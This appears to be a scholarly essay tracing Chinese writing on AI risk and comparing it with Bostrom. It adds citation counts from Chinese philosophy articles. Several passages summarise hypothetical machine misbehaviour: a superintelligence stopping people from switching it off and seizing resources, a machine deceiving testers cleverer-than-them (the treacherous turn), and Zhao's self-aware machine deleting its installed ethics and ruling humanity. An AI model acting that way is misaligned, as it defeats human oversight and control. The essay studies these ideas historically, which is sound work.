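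The Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century* (二十一世紀) came somewhat closer in December 1999, in *站在美好新世紀的門檻上* ("On the threshold of a wonderful new century"). Chen Fangzheng (陳方正) evidently wrote it, since the editors' afterword credits him with the issue's essay on the unstoppable advance of technology. Chen expected robots with some intelligence to provide all kinds of services within ten or twenty years, if not sooner. He thought that five thousand years of technical accumulation could no longer be reversed or halted. He asked whether people, being weak, selfish, greedy and foolish, could control and make good use of the giant they had let out of the bottle.

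Brundage also used a genie to explain Bostrom. Brundage's genie takes its orders too literally, whereas Chen's is dangerous because its masters are not fit to have one, and better masters would solve the problem. The shared image is little evidence of influence, since both writers could have taken it from the *Arabian Nights* without either knowing of the other.

### Liu Yidong and knowledge that cannot be undone

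Liu Yidong (刘益东), a researcher at the Institute for the History of Natural Sciences in Beijing, developed a full argument that humanity is heading for ruin. In *科技重大风险与人类安全危机* ("Major technological risks and the crisis of human security"), Liu (2020) says that he introduced the argument's central concept, 致毁知识 ("ruin-causing knowledge"), in 1999. The term covers the core principles and techniques behind anything that could cause a devastating disaster. His examples include nuclear fission, the chain reaction, recombinant DNA and gene editing. Knowledge counts as ruin-causing because of the destructive power of its possible uses, whatever its discoverers intended.

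The argument has four premises:

- The good and bad effects of advanced technology do not cancel out.
- Scientific and technical knowledge cannot be undone. A country can destroy its nuclear weapons but not the knowledge of how to make them.
- People tend to apply what they know, and rivalry gives them a special reason to apply the most destructive knowledge, since whoever falls behind gets beaten.
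- Research feeds its own growth, driven by curiosity, competition and capital, and does not stop at a convenient point.

Liu concludes that, under the model of development that prevails in rich countries, nobody can produce useful knowledge without also producing ruinous knowledge. In Liu's view, the danger accumulates, and disaster is inevitable unless the model changes.

The conclusion does not follow, because knowledge can be permanent without the yearly risk being permanent. People may also accumulate knowledge of how to protect themselves. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the risk of catastrophe stays at 1% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a century is about 63%, and it approaches certainty as the centuries pass. If the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every ten years, the total chance never rises above roughly 18%.

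Liu's first premise seems to rule out protection against dangerous technologies, but his examples support only the weaker claim that a technology's benefits cannot compensate for a catastrophe. He says that nuclear medicine cannot make up for a nuclear war and that gene therapy cannot make up for an epidemic caused by a genetic weapon. Many people would accept that, but a vaccine can make the epidemic less likely or less deadly. To reach his conclusion, Liu also has to show that such protection will keep failing.

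Liu spends much of the 2020 paper trying to show this. He argues that ethical rules and laws cannot bind every laboratory in the world's countries and territories, which he counts as 233, and that a dangerous discovery only has to be made once. He cites an American team that went to Mexico to use a "three-parent baby" technique forbidden in the United States. He also describes a dilemma about banning research. While there is still time for a ban, nobody knows enough to see that it is needed, and by the time they do, related discoveries have made it too late. A very wide ban might work, but hardly anyone would agree to it. Some of his figures are less persuasive. He says American laboratory leaks rose from 16 in 2004 to 269 in 2010, but better reporting might explain part of the rise.

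For those who remain unsure, Liu also argues that humanity loses some time if it heeds the pessimists and they are wrong, but may lose its last chance to correct the mistake if it heeds the optimists and they are wrong. He thinks a few decades' delay matters little to a species with a long future. People waiting for a medical treatment might disagree, so the difference between the two losses is smaller than he suggests, though it doesn't disappear.

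Liu's own account puts the concept three years before Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk, as well as long before *Superintelligence*. His notes allow a somewhat finer dating:

| Part of Liu's position | Text of his own that he cites for it |
|---|---|
| Definition of ruin-causing knowledge | Journal article, 2000 |
| Good and bad effects do not cancel out; danger accumulates | Journal article, 2002 |
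| Small players and robots can make enormous mistakes | Journal article, 2016 |
| The four premises set out as a list | Journal article, 2019 |
| People of lesser ability cannot detect traps set by those of greater ability | Magazine article, 2020 |

Liu calls the idea in the last row the "law of being deceived from above" (高位蒙蔽定律). His example is that a second-rate military strategist will not see through a first-rate strategist's trick. Liu applies the idea to technology and to doping in sport. Applied to superintelligence, it becomes a reason to distrust tests of a machine cleverer than its testers, which is close to the treacherous turn. The earliest date for the idea in his notes is 2020, when *Superintelligence* had been on sale in China for years, so it would be a mistake to date it to 1999 with his earlier views and count it as an early Chinese discovery.

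By 2020 Liu certainly knew of Bostrom. He praises Bostrom's concept and classification of existential risks, but complains that a 2017 report from Bostrom's group never questioned the Western model of economic and technical development. He does not mention *Superintelligence*. This would fit a writer who formed his position before reading Bostrom, but it would also fit anyone writing about weapons and biology, so the dates are much better evidence that his position came first.

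Liu's argument is independent of Bostrom but still draws on Western sources. He quotes Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb, as saying that scientists find things because it is possible to find them. He also quotes the American philosopher Richard Rorty as saying that humanity survived fifty years of the bomb by pure chance. Liu uses the prisoner's dilemma, and he names another dilemma after a magic ring (魔戒) whose power nobody can resist. 魔戒 is also the usual Chinese title of *The Lord of the Rings*. He does not mention Wiener. Hiroshima is an obvious common source, since anyone who thought hard about nuclear weapons after 1945 could see that the knowledge would outlast the bombs.

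Liu also says little about machines in this argument. Its agents are governments, companies, terrorists and careless scientists, and he mentions robots only in passing, as one more party that might misuse a technology. In *底线思维与科技审度* ("Bottom-line thinking and the reconsideration of science and technology"), Liu (2024) does begin with the boom in AI, but he treats it as a new case of an old problem, a defective model of development with weak protection against its risks.

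One part of Liu's reasoning does resemble instrumental convergence. He argues that countries with quite different aims all seek the most destructive knowledge, because no country can risk being weaker than its rivals, whatever it wants. Liu's countries are driven by each other, while Bostrom's machine would have reason to acquire resources even if it were alone in the world. A philosopher could still get from the first idea to the second without reading Bostrom, though Liu did not.

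### Could machines overtake people?

Lü Naiji (吕乃基), a philosopher of technology at Southeast University in Nanjing, asked directly whether machines can surpass people. *评“太聪明的机器人”* ("On 'the robot that is too clever'"; Lü 2010) responds to an April 2009 newspaper article about Adam, a robot scientist built by Ross King's group in Wales. Adam studied yeast genes of unknown function. It guessed which gene was responsible for an enzyme, removed that gene, watched how the yeast grew, and used the result to choose its next experiment. King's team then confirmed its findings by hand.

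Lü answers that a machine can overtake the people of the past but not the people of its own time. When a robot takes over the technician's job, the technician's former supervisor moves on to harder work, and when the robot becomes the supervisor, the scientist moves up again. As a formula, if *H*(*t*) is what people can do in year *t*, and machines are always *d* years behind, machines can do *H*(*t* − *d*), so they eventually pass any fixed human standard but never catch up with the current one.

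All of this depends on *d* staying above zero, and Lü gives no reason why it should. In his argument, people design every new generation of machines. He never considers Good's case, in which machines take over the design work, although his own example is a machine doing research.

In his theory, machines first take over the abilities that people can turn into a procedure, so calculation and inference go early, while the arts, which depend on intuition, go last. He sets no limit to the process but holds that people will always develop some function that machines do not yet have. That claim is much weaker than it sounds, because it could be true even if machines were ahead in everything that decides who holds power.

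Lü reports Hans Moravec's view that robots roughly repeat the course of biological evolution, and he tests some of Kurzweil's forecasts. He finds that the computer musicians predicted for 2009 had not put human musicians out of work, but that the chess computer Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov a year earlier than Kurzweil expected. Lü wrote this before *The Singularity Is Near* was translated into Chinese, so Kurzweil's forecasts were already in circulation. Lü's reference list contains nothing by Kurzweil or Moravec, so he may have known their work second-hand.

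But Lü's conclusion differs from Kurzweil's. Nothing in his essay depends on accelerating returns, and his idea that people and machines develop together owes at least as much to Marx as to Kurzweil. Marx remarked that time is the space of human development, and Lü extends this to robots. He ends by asking what "humanity" is and answers that whoever survives is humanity. This line comes from a 2009 Chinese blog post and anticipates Zhai's later view of conscious machines as descendants. Lü drew on a British robot, two American forecasters, Marx and a Chinese blogger, so his argument has no single national origin.

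Newspapers carried a simpler version of the fear. On 25 June 2014, eight days before *Superintelligence* came out in English, *Science and Technology Daily* (科技日报, 2014) published *机器人“进化”卡在哪?* ("Where is the 'evolution' of robots stuck?"), an article about what robots still could not do. It reported Hawking's warning, given on an American television show earlier that month, that AI could become a real danger in the not-too-distant future. It also mentioned films in which robots rule the world, and remarked that people were developing AI while worrying that it would one day become the world's master. The foreign sources in this passage were Hawking and films, not Bostrom's book.

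### Huang Tiejun's "superbrain"

Huang Tiejun (黄铁军), a computer scientist at Peking University, published an article in 2015 on whether a machine "superbrain" could match or surpass the human brain. According to Logogram's newsletter article *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he argued that there was no fundamental barrier. He held that engineers could approximate the brain in hardware or in simulation, that electronic devices outperform neurons, that training data accumulate, and that machines can run without rest and cooperate in any number. He also argued that machines could improve themselves recursively, which is Good's intelligence explosion. Lü's essay does not include this step.

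The available evidence does not show whether Huang took the idea from Bostrom. His article and the Chinese edition of *Superintelligence* both date from 2015, but the month of neither is known, so we can't tell which came first. Even knowing the order would settle little, since Huang could have read the English edition, and a professor of computer science would hardly have needed Bostrom to learn about self-improving machines. Huang's references might help identify his source, but Logogram does not list them.

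Huang's argument has some similarities to Kurzweil's. Huang relied on exponential trends in technology and hoped that people would go beyond their physical limits and merge into the superbrain's grander evolution. Both are prominent themes in Kurzweil. Huang also expected general machine intelligence around 2045, the year of Kurzweil's singularity. The shared year is weaker evidence because Huang may have chosen a round number of years, since 2045 is thirty years after 2015, and in 2024 he said "in 20 years", which gives almost the same date. Second-hand accounts such as Wang's column also gave the date, so Huang could have used it without reading Kurzweil.

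Turing is certainly one source, since Huang closed with a classical Chinese version of Turing's line that we can see only a short distance ahead but can see plenty that needs doing. Because the quotation is famous, Huang may have known it without knowing Turing's prediction that machines would take control, which is older than anything by Kurzweil or Bostrom.

Huang seems to have leaned away from Bostrom's view of the machine's character. He hoped that a superbrain would be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than people are, as though greater intelligence brought a broader mind, which it need not do under the orthogonality thesis. Huang admitted that he might be too optimistic and that people might meet either angels or devils, so he did not rule out a hostile machine. But allowing for that possibility is different from arguing that a machine could be dangerous without ill will.

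In the same year that CITIC published Bostrom's book, Chinese readers could also find the idea of recursive self-improvement in an article by Huang, a Chinese scientist. Huang is not a philosopher, and his article cannot show where philosophers got their ideas. Han Shuifa teaches at the same university as Huang, but there is no evidence that he read the article. Still, if a philosopher at their university in Beijing later wrote about self-improving machines, Huang would be as plausible a source as Bostrom's book.

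### The arguments about a machine's goals

The table compares the three fullest arguments with the checklist. Liu's column follows his restatement of 2020, so it includes later additions.

| Western argument | Liu | Lü | Huang, as Logogram summarises him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines surpass and replace people | No, the danger is mostly people with too much power | Considers it and denies it | Machines may surpass people, who may merge with them |
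| Intelligence explosion | No, though knowledge feeds its own growth | No | Yes |
| Accelerating returns and the singularity | Rapid growth without a singularity | Some of Kurzweil's forecasts | Exponential trends, with a date near 2045 |
| Orthogonality thesis | No | No | Hopes for the opposite |
| Instrumental convergence | Only a parallel among rival countries | No | Not mentioned |
| Control problem | Controls research, not machines | A passing call to guide development | Leaves angels or devils open |
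| Decisive strategic advantage and singleton | One person might gain power of life and death over the world | No | Not mentioned |

The gaps are mostly in the lower half, where Bostrom's most distinctive arguments are. Three authors are too few to show that Chinese writers had their own ideas about replacement and runaway technology but got the reasoning about goals from him. No Chinese statement of orthogonality or instrumental convergence from before 2015 has been found so far, but the search has been narrow. It has not covered CNKI, the main database of Chinese journals, or back issues of 自然辩证法通讯 (*Journal of Dialectics of Nature*) and 哲学研究 (*Philosophical Research*) from the 1950s to the 1980s, where any debate about thinking machines is likely to have appeared. It also has not covered Hu Jiaqi's book 拯救人类 ("Saving humanity"). A single search for papers by Tong Tianxiang (童天湘) on intelligent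 machines found none, which is very weak evidence that he wrote none.

An early Chinese statement would still need checking for foreign sources, because Chinese researchers had contact with Western AI research before Kurzweil was translated. Logogram reports that Zhang Bo (张钹) helped set up an AI research group at Tsinghua University in 1978 and spent two years at the University of Illinois as part of that work. In 2022 Zhang recalled an old assumption that people would lose control of robots only when the robots' intelligence approached or surpassed human intelligence. He did not say who first made this assumption or in which country.

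## What footnotes and reference lists show

Zhang Bo recalled the old assumption about robots without naming a source. Scholars customarily name their sources in journal articles, so footnotes and reference lists are the most direct evidence of what a philosopher had come across. Citation analysis, the systematic study of these references, became practical on a large scale in the 1960s, when Eugene Garfield created the Science Citation Index, which listed the later articles that cited an earlier one.

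A reference to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is stronger evidence of exposure to the book than the date of its Chinese edition. But the reference may concern a minor point while the author's main argument came from somewhere else, so a useful count also has to record what each reference is used for.

### How to count references

The work has six steps:

1. Choose the texts by a rule fixed beforehand, such as every article in ten named journals from 2015 to 2025 with 超级智能 ("superintelligence") in the abstract. Without a rule, it is easy to pick articles already known to cite Bostrom.
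2. Standardise the names, so that every spelling of an author's name counts as one person.
3. Record the edition and language of each work.
4. Count the references, after deciding whether a book that appears in four notes counts once or four times.
5. Code the citation function of each reference (support, concept, dispute or mere mention) from the sentence it belongs to.
6. Look for works that the same articles cite together. If two works keep appearing side by side, they probably belong to one discussion, and an author who cites several such works has probably read into it.

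Most Chinese studies of this kind rely on two databases. CNKI (中国知网) holds journals, theses, conference papers and newspapers. CSSCI (中文社会科学引文索引, the Chinese Social Sciences Citation Index), which Nanjing University developed, covers only selected journals in the humanities and social sciences. It also records their references, which makes it better suited to this question. Researchers often combine the two by searching CNKI and keeping only the articles from CSSCI journals.

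A search of that kind misses essays on WeChat, public lectures, most books, and the work Chinese scholars publish abroad. *人文社科领域人工智能研究论文及基金项目分析* ("Analysis of research papers and funded projects on AI in the humanities and social sciences"; Wuhan University Library, 2021) found 8,439 papers on AI since 2017 in the main international indexes for those fields. China accounted for 1,159 of them, about 14%, second only to the United States.

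### Published studies of Chinese writing on AI

A brief search found no published count of references to Bostrom or Kurzweil in Chinese philosophy. The closest studies count papers and topics instead.

The Wuhan librarians also searched CSSCI journals for AI papers and found 6,188 published between 2017 and September 2021. *中国人工智能研究热点与趋势* ("Hotspots and trends in Chinese AI research"), a study from the philosophy of science department at the University of Science and Technology of China, analysed the CSSCI papers on AI from 2017 to 2023. It found that the field began to grow in 2017 and surged in 2018. Most papers came from philosophy, management, education and law. AI ethics was one of the main subjects, and the study listed the status of intelligent machines among those likely to become prominent.

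*Visualized Analysis of the Philosophical Study of Science and Technology in China* (Wang Wenjing and Xing Dongmei, 2023) uses CiteSpace, a program that maps research literature, to analyse papers on science and technology published between 2000 and 2020 in five leading philosophy journals in CNKI. It reports progress across the subject, including work on how science and technology relate to nature and to the humanities. These findings are too broad to show where an argument about superintelligence came from.

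The dates suggest that Chinese philosophers might have written more about superintelligence after 2016 for a reason besides the translation of Bostrom and AlphaGo's victories. Wuhan University Library points to the State Council's national AI plan of July 2017, after which Chinese papers on the subject multiplied. A philosopher who took up AI in 2018 may have been responding to new research money and official encouragement. However, both studies of CSSCI papers begin in 2017, so they cannot show how much slower growth was before the plan.

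According to the Wuhan librarians, the number of papers in international journals rose slowly in 2017 and 2018 and sharply in 2019, while the Chinese surge came in 2018. Chinese academics apparently took up the subject before it became popular abroad. However, these totals include papers on school teaching and contract law, and an author can borrow an argument from one Western book even if Western publications have not surged.

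*Bibliometric Analysis of Research on Artificial Intelligence in Information Science* (Wang Linxu and Yan Chengxi, 2020) examines highly cited papers, the works that papers cite together, and the keywords they share. The same procedure applied to philosophy journals could show whether Bostrom belongs to a group of writers whom Chinese authors regularly cite together, and who else is in it.

### Four Chinese spellings of one name

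Standardising the names would take some care. Five articles on AI by Chinese philosophers, published between 2016 and 2026, spell Bostrom's name in four ways:

| Spelling | Article |
|---|---|
| 波斯特洛姆 | Zhai and Peng (2016) |
| 博斯特罗姆 | Han (2019); Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun (2023) |
| 鲍斯彻姆 | Yang (2025) |
| 波斯特罗姆 | Sun, Jia and Zhang (孙, 贾 and 张, 2026) |

The spellings differ because each transcribes the sound of Bostrom's name, and several Chinese characters can represent each syllable. A search for 博斯特罗姆, the most common of the four, would find only two of the five articles. If the spellings occurred in the same proportions elsewhere, that search would find 40% of the Chinese articles that name him.

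The loss also distorts comparisons between authors. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 articles name Bostrom and 100 name Kurzweil, and that 40 use the most common Chinese spelling of Bostrom and 90 use the most common spelling of Kurzweil. If we searched only for those spellings, Kurzweil would seem more than twice as influential.

Names are also written inconsistently in Latin letters. Sun and colleagues cite *Superintelligence* once under "Nick Bostrom" and once under "Nick, B", as if Nick were the surname, and a program would probably count these as two people. Han spells Yampolskiy's name correctly in one note and as "Yampolski" in another.

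Yang calls Yoshua Bengio 约书亚, the usual Chinese form of "Joshua", and adds "Bengio Yoshua" in Latin letters. A search for Bengio's surname in Chinese would miss this passage. The Chinese name also supports the explanation suggested earlier for "Joshua" in the English abstract of Yang's other 2025 article.

A subtler error occurs when an automatic count credits a chapter in an edited book to the book's editors. Han names Yudkowsky in his text, but his note gives only pages 342–343 of *Global Catastrophic Risks* and its editors, Bostrom and Ćirković. An automatic count would credit Bostrom with three of Han's notes and Yudkowsky with none, when the correct figures are two and one.

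### A small count from five articles

The count below uses the same five articles, which were chosen because their texts or notes are freely available. They are not a representative sample of Chinese philosophy.

Zhai and Peng's article on "strong AI" was mentioned earlier. Han's article is *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the age of artificial intelligence"), from the June 2019 issue of 中国社会科学 (*Social Sciences in China*). Wang Xiaoyang, a philosopher of mind at Xiamen University, and his doctoral student Ma Xun wrote *从单智慧体社会到多智慧体社会* ("From a homo-intelligence society to a hetero-intelligence society"). Yang's *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* ("Reflections on the continuity theory of AI, and an ontological analysis") is also from *Social Sciences in China*. The newest article is *哲学 AI* ("Philosophical AI"), by Sun Xiangchen, a philosopher at Fudan, and two co-authors from Microsoft.

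| Article | Notes or references | To Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | Edition of Bostrom | To Kurzweil | To others on the dangers or limits of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and Peng | 23 notes | 6 | Chinese, 2015 | 1 | Hawking 1, Russell 1 |
| Han | 26 notes | 2 | English, 2014 | 0 | Tegmark 2, Yampolskiy 2, Yudkowsky 1, Wilks 1 |
| Wang and Ma | 16 references | 1, cited four times | English, 2014 | 1, cited once | None |
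| Yang | Notes omitted online | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Sun and colleagues | 26 notes | 2 | English, 2014 | 0 | None |

(Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT whose book *Life 3.0* discusses the future of intelligent machines.)

Automatic citation counts can be wrong, as the row for Yang shows. The version of his article on the Academy of Social Sciences' website leaves out the notes, with a line at the end to say so. A program that collected articles from the web would record no citations for Yang, and some of his quotations would seem to have no source.

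The columns also measure slightly different things. Wang and Ma's journal lists each work once at the end, so Bostrom accounts for one of 16 references, or 6%. He accounts for four of the 22 citations in their text, or 18%. Han and Sun's journals print a new note for each citation, so their figures are closer to a count of citations in the text.

Bostrom accounts for 11 of the 91 entries (12%) in the four articles with available notes. Six of those 11 come from Zhai and Peng's article. Without it, his share falls to 5 of 68 (7%), so a single article can change the result considerably in a sample this small.

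All four articles cite Bostrom at least once, but this is weak evidence that most such articles do. If only half of them cited him, four chosen at random would all do so one time in 16. The evidence here is weaker still, since the articles by Zhai and Peng and by Han attracted attention partly because they cite him.

### What the references are for

The notes do not show that Bostrom persuaded these authors that superintelligence is dangerous. Of the 11 entries in the table, Zhai and Peng's six give only the book's details and a location in the Kindle file, so the notes alone do not show what the references do. The other three articles refer to Bostrom eight times, counting each of Wang and Ma's four citations separately:

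- Wang and Ma take concepts from him all four times. They use his definition of superintelligence and his division of it into three forms: one that works faster than people, one made up of many smaller intelligences, and one that is better in quality.
- Han uses him once to support the claim that present-day AI mostly does not imitate the way people think. In the other note he reports Bostrom's idea of the singleton and follows it at once with Wilks's objection that it amounts to science fiction.
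- Sun and colleagues mention him once as an example of the philosophical worries of the 2010s. Their other note supports the claim that "alignment" with human values falls far short of what would be needed to restrain AI.

Four of the references supply a concept, two support a claim, one introduces a disputed view and one is only a mention. Only the note on alignment cites Bostrom to support a claim about danger. None of the eight passages mentions orthogonality or instrumental convergence, the arguments that would be hardest to explain without reference to him.

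Another reader might code some of these notes differently. Han's note on the singleton could count as supplying a concept, since he has to explain the word before he can report the objection. Careful studies therefore have two people code the notes separately and measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If *p* is the share of notes on which they agree and *e* is the share expected by chance, kappa is (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*). If the two coders disagreed only on Han's note, *p* would be 7/8, and *e*, calculated from how often each coder uses each category, would be about 0.39. That one disagreement among eight notes would lower kappa from 1 to about 0.79.

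How often a source is cited can also be a poor guide to its importance. Wang and Ma cite Bostrom four times and Kurzweil only once, for his prediction of a singularity in 2045. But they later infer from that prediction that superintelligence will inevitably appear, and this inference is one of the main steps in their article. They could have used someone else's definitions instead of Bostrom's and changed very little.

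Zhai and Peng cite Bostrom's book by Kindle location, which suggests which parts they used. Of the file's 5,236 locations, they cite 328, 518, 685, 867, 1,199 and 2,416. The first five are in the first quarter of the file, and the last is a little before the middle. Bostrom does not discuss a machine's motives until the seventh of his fifteen chapters, so most of these notes probably concern the earlier material on the history of AI and the possible routes to superintelligence.

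The paper's six references to Bostrom all come before note 17. Its conclusion on machine ethics, which argues that conscious machines would be humanity's descendants, cites other works in notes 21 and 22 but not Bostrom.

### Works that appear together

Besides Bostrom, only three authors are cited in more than one of the four articles. Kurzweil is in Zhai and Peng's notes and in Wang and Ma's reference list. Dreyfus and Searle are in Wang and Ma's list and in Sun and colleagues' notes.

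Han is the only one of these authors to cite several specialists on superintelligence, and he includes Bostrom's critic Wilks. This is good evidence that he had read into the Western debate, including the objections.

By contrast, Wang and Ma's list is mostly philosophy of mind, including Thomas Nagel on what it is like to be a bat and Hilary Putnam on the mental life of machines. Twelve of the 16 works are by Western authors, but only the books by Bostrom and Kurzweil are about superintelligence. Measuring Western influence by the share of Western authors would therefore give 75%, but this figure shows very little about where the fear of machines came from.

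The four Chinese works on the list are perhaps more useful to a historian. Wang wrote or co-wrote three of them, including a July 2015 article on whether AI can surpass human intelligence. The 2023 argument that general AI is impossible in principle relies on that article. To find out whether the argument owes something to Bostrom, a historian would have to examine the 2015 article, which appeared in the same year that CITIC published *Superintelligence* in Chinese.

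### The edition cited and the date of reading

Of the four articles in this sample with available notes, three cite the English version of *Superintelligence* rather than the Chinese translation, although all three appeared at least three years after the translation. Since their notes do not show that the writers used the translation, its publication date cannot be used to date their reading of the book.

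Han's notes allow a closer estimate of when he read his sources. He could have read *Superintelligence* at any time between its publication in July 2014 and the publication of his own article in June 2019, almost five years later. For Yudkowsky's paper in the Oxford volume of 2008, the range is almost eleven years. But he also cites a 2016 book by Yampolskiy, Tegmark's 2017 book and an article by Wilks in the winter 2017 issue of *AI Magazine*, so he must have done some of his reading in 2017 or later. He may well have read Bostrom then too. By then the Chinese edition had been available for about two years or more, but he still cited the English.

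The note on Yudkowsky shows that his paper reached at least one prominent philosopher in Beijing, apparently not through the free translation on the website of Yudkowsky's institute. Han's page numbers come from the Oxford volume, which the translation did not reproduce, and nobody has shown that a Chinese philosopher has read the translation.

Han cites Kant, Sartre and the German philosopher Hans Jonas in Chinese translation, although he is a Kant scholar and presumably reads German. So his English notes don't show that he prefers to read foreign works in the original. Wang and Ma cite Kurzweil in Chinese and Bostrom in English on the same list, though both books existed in both languages. Authors may cite whichever edition they have at hand, or the one they think readers or editors will find more respectable. They could also read Bostrom in Chinese and look up the English page before submitting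 the article.

Comparing the wording would be a better test. If Wang and Ma use the same Chinese names for Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence as CITIC's edition does, they had probably seen that edition, whatever their reference list cites.

### Ornamental notes and missing ones

Some notes cite a famous work that the author has not used. Sun and colleagues' references to Bostrom give no page numbers, so a reader who wants to know why alignment is not enough has to search the whole book. They may have read it, but a summary would have been enough to write these references.

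Other details in the article's notes suggest that references can be picked up second-hand. For the proposal that gave artificial intelligence its name in the 1950s, the article cites a web page with an access date of 1 October 2006, more than nineteen years before the article came out. The date may be a misprint, but it could also have been copied from an older bibliography. The note for a 2020 piece by Chalmers on the language model GPT-3 gives unusually clear evidence of how a source was found. Its link is the kind that email newsletters use to record who clicks, and it leads to Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, so whoever added the note had probably come across the piece through a newsletter.

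Borrowed ideas can also appear without a note. Zhai and Peng report in their conclusion that AI is developing with "accelerating returns" (加速回报). They put Kurzweil's phrase in quotation marks but attribute it only to some of the more rational researchers. Han mentions people who believe the singularity is near without naming any of them. In his opening paragraph he warns, also without a note, that superintelligence might dominate, enslave or even destroy humanity. He may have thought the fear too familiar to need a source.

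Footnotes and reference lists rarely record films. Wang and Ma describe a future in which superintelligence enslaves people and feeds on them, and compare it to *The Matrix*. They mention the film twice and a television series once, but neither is on their reference list. A count of references would miss science fiction, which is a common source. Zhai and Peng are unusual in giving *Frankenstein* its own note.

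When an essayist cites few sources, the absence of Bostrom's name is weak evidence that the essayist hasn't read him. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of academic authors who have read Bostrom cite him, but only 20% of essayists who have read him do. If we start with a 50% chance that an author has read him, a missing reference lowers that chance to about 9% for an academic but only to about 44% for an essayist.

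Citation counts can also miss Western arguments that arrive through Chinese writers. Yang mentions Bostrom alongside Hinton when remarking that hardly anyone treats superintelligence as a political problem. He names Zhao Tingyang at least five times and takes a central concept from him. If Zhao had taken an argument from a Western book, Yang could have picked it up from Zhao and credited him, and a count of Yang's notes would record a Chinese source.

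## Zhao Tingyang's argument compared with Bostrom's

If Yang took part of his view of superintelligence from Zhao Tingyang, the next question is where Zhao got it. In 2018 Zhao published an essay on the near worries (近忧) and distant concerns (远虑) of artificial intelligence, terms taken from Confucius's saying that a person without distant concerns is sure to have near worries. Jeffrey Ding headed his translation "The Bostrom of China?", which makes Zhao the obvious author to compare with Bostrom step by step.

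Ding, in *ChinAI Newsletter #14*, summarises Zhao's worries and proposals in the 2018 essay but leaves out most of the reasoning that connects them. Zhao gives that reasoning in another essay, 技术的无限进步也许是一场不可信任的赌博 ("The infinite advancement of technology may be a dangerous gamble"), written for a volume that grew out of two years of discussions at the Berggruen Institute, a research organisation with a centre in Beijing. An English translation appeared in 2021. The argument map below is based on the gamble essay, and Zhao may have connected his points differently in the 2018 essay.

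### The near worries

Ding lists four near-term worries: a paradox about self-driving cars, unemployment, estrangement between people, and AI weapons. Zhao distinguishes the self-driving car paradox from the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. On unemployment, he discusses Marx's failure to foresee high technology.

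In the gamble essay, Zhao treats unemployment as a temporary problem, because earlier technical revolutions also destroyed jobs and created new ones. He is more worried that if machines provide every service, people will no longer work or need one another, and will lose interest in each other. On his Confucian view, this would be a disaster, because people become human, in more than the biological sense, by recognising others as human. Humanity could therefore lose something essential even if everyone were alive and well fed and no machine were in charge.

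Zhao also fears that a small class of enhanced, long-lived people would use technology to keep everyone else from getting the same enhancements. He thinks wars over these privileges might destroy humanity before any machine could.

None of these worries requires a machine smarter than people, and none is on the checklist of Western arguments. Zhao's division of concerns into near and distant is less distinctive. Hawking drew a similar division in his often-quoted remark about short-term and long-term control, so Zhao might have read about it in a newspaper and taken only the wording from Confucius.

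### The distant concern, step by step

Zhao concludes that a self-aware machine more powerful than people would end humanity's control over its own future. The table divides his argument into eight premises and a conclusion.

| | Zhao's step | Nearest step in Bostrom | Compared with Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Modern people think they may decide for themselves what a human being is, and they will choose the most capable version | None | Absent |
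| 2 | Everyone pursues their own advantage, so nobody stops a technology that endangers all | Rival projects compete, and one may gain a decisive lead | Changed |
| 3 | People can control any machine that lacks self-awareness, however capable it is | A capable machine is dangerous if its goal leaves people out | Changed |
| 4 | Greater ability does not produce self-awareness, so scientists would have to build it in | Machines design better machines, and their ability grows rapidly | Changed |
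| 5 | A self-aware machine can examine its own rules and rewrite them | A machine can improve itself but has reason to keep its final goal | Changed |
| 6 | It will put its own interests first and delete any ethics that people installed | It will protect whatever goals it already has | Changed |
| 7 | A machine with preferences will want power so that it can act on them | Agents with very different goals seek the same means | Same |
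| 8 | The machine will be far more powerful than people, who will have to accept its rule | Humanity's fate will depend on the machine, as the gorillas' depends on people | Same |
| | So people lose their sovereignty, even if the machine treats them well | A machine with the right values could benefit people enormously | Changed |

Two of the eight premises are the same, five are changed and one is absent. These totals depend on how a reader divides the argument, so they matter less than which steps differ and how.

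Zhao bases his first premise on a history that begins in the Middle Ages. He says that medieval scholars studied nature to understand God, and found that the most remarkable thing in nature was the human being. Petrarch, the fourteenth-century Italian scholar, put human self-reflection at the centre of knowledge. Descartes, Kant and others then held that people make their own laws. Eventually people came to believe they could remake themselves, first through education, later through eugenics, and now through gene editing and AI. Bostrom's argument does not need such a history, because it concerns what would happen if somebody built a superintelligence, whatever their reasons.

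Zhao's account of why people take the risk also differs from the one in the Chinese translation of Yudkowsky's 2006 paper. Yudkowsky thinks hardly anyone would press a button knowing that it would cause a global catastrophe, so he expects the catastrophe to come from a mistake. Zhao thinks people can see the danger and still be unable to resist. In his view, they often reason very well about how to reach goals that make no sense.

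### Self-awareness and goals

The largest difference is in the third premise. Zhao argues that every machine surpasses people at its own job, so superior ability is nothing new. In his view, AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, threatens nobody, and neither would a robot that could do many jobs. He holds that only self-awareness makes a machine dangerous, a claim he also makes in the first sentence of the abstract of *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?* (2019).

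By 2022 Zhao had made self-awareness part of his definition of superintelligence. That year he published a short book, 人工智能的神话或悲歌 ("The myth or elegy of artificial intelligence"). According to Zhou's *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, the book's subject is "Super Artificial Intelligence", which surpasses general artificial intelligence and is also self-conscious. A machine that outperformed people in almost every field without being self-aware would be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition but not by Zhao's.

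Bostrom's and Zhao's arguments lead to different conclusions about a machine that is far cleverer than any person but has no self-awareness and only one goal, to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. By Bostrom's reasoning, the machine is dangerous. More computers would let it calculate more digits, so it has reason to take the materials and energy that people need, and to stop anyone from switching it off. By Zhao's reasoning, it is a tool that people can control.

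In Zhao's own example about pi, an ordinary computer asked for the last digit goes on calculating forever because it cannot step back and see that the question has no answer. Zhao uses this to show how limited a machine is, whereas Bostrom uses endless calculation to show how dangerous a silly goal can be.

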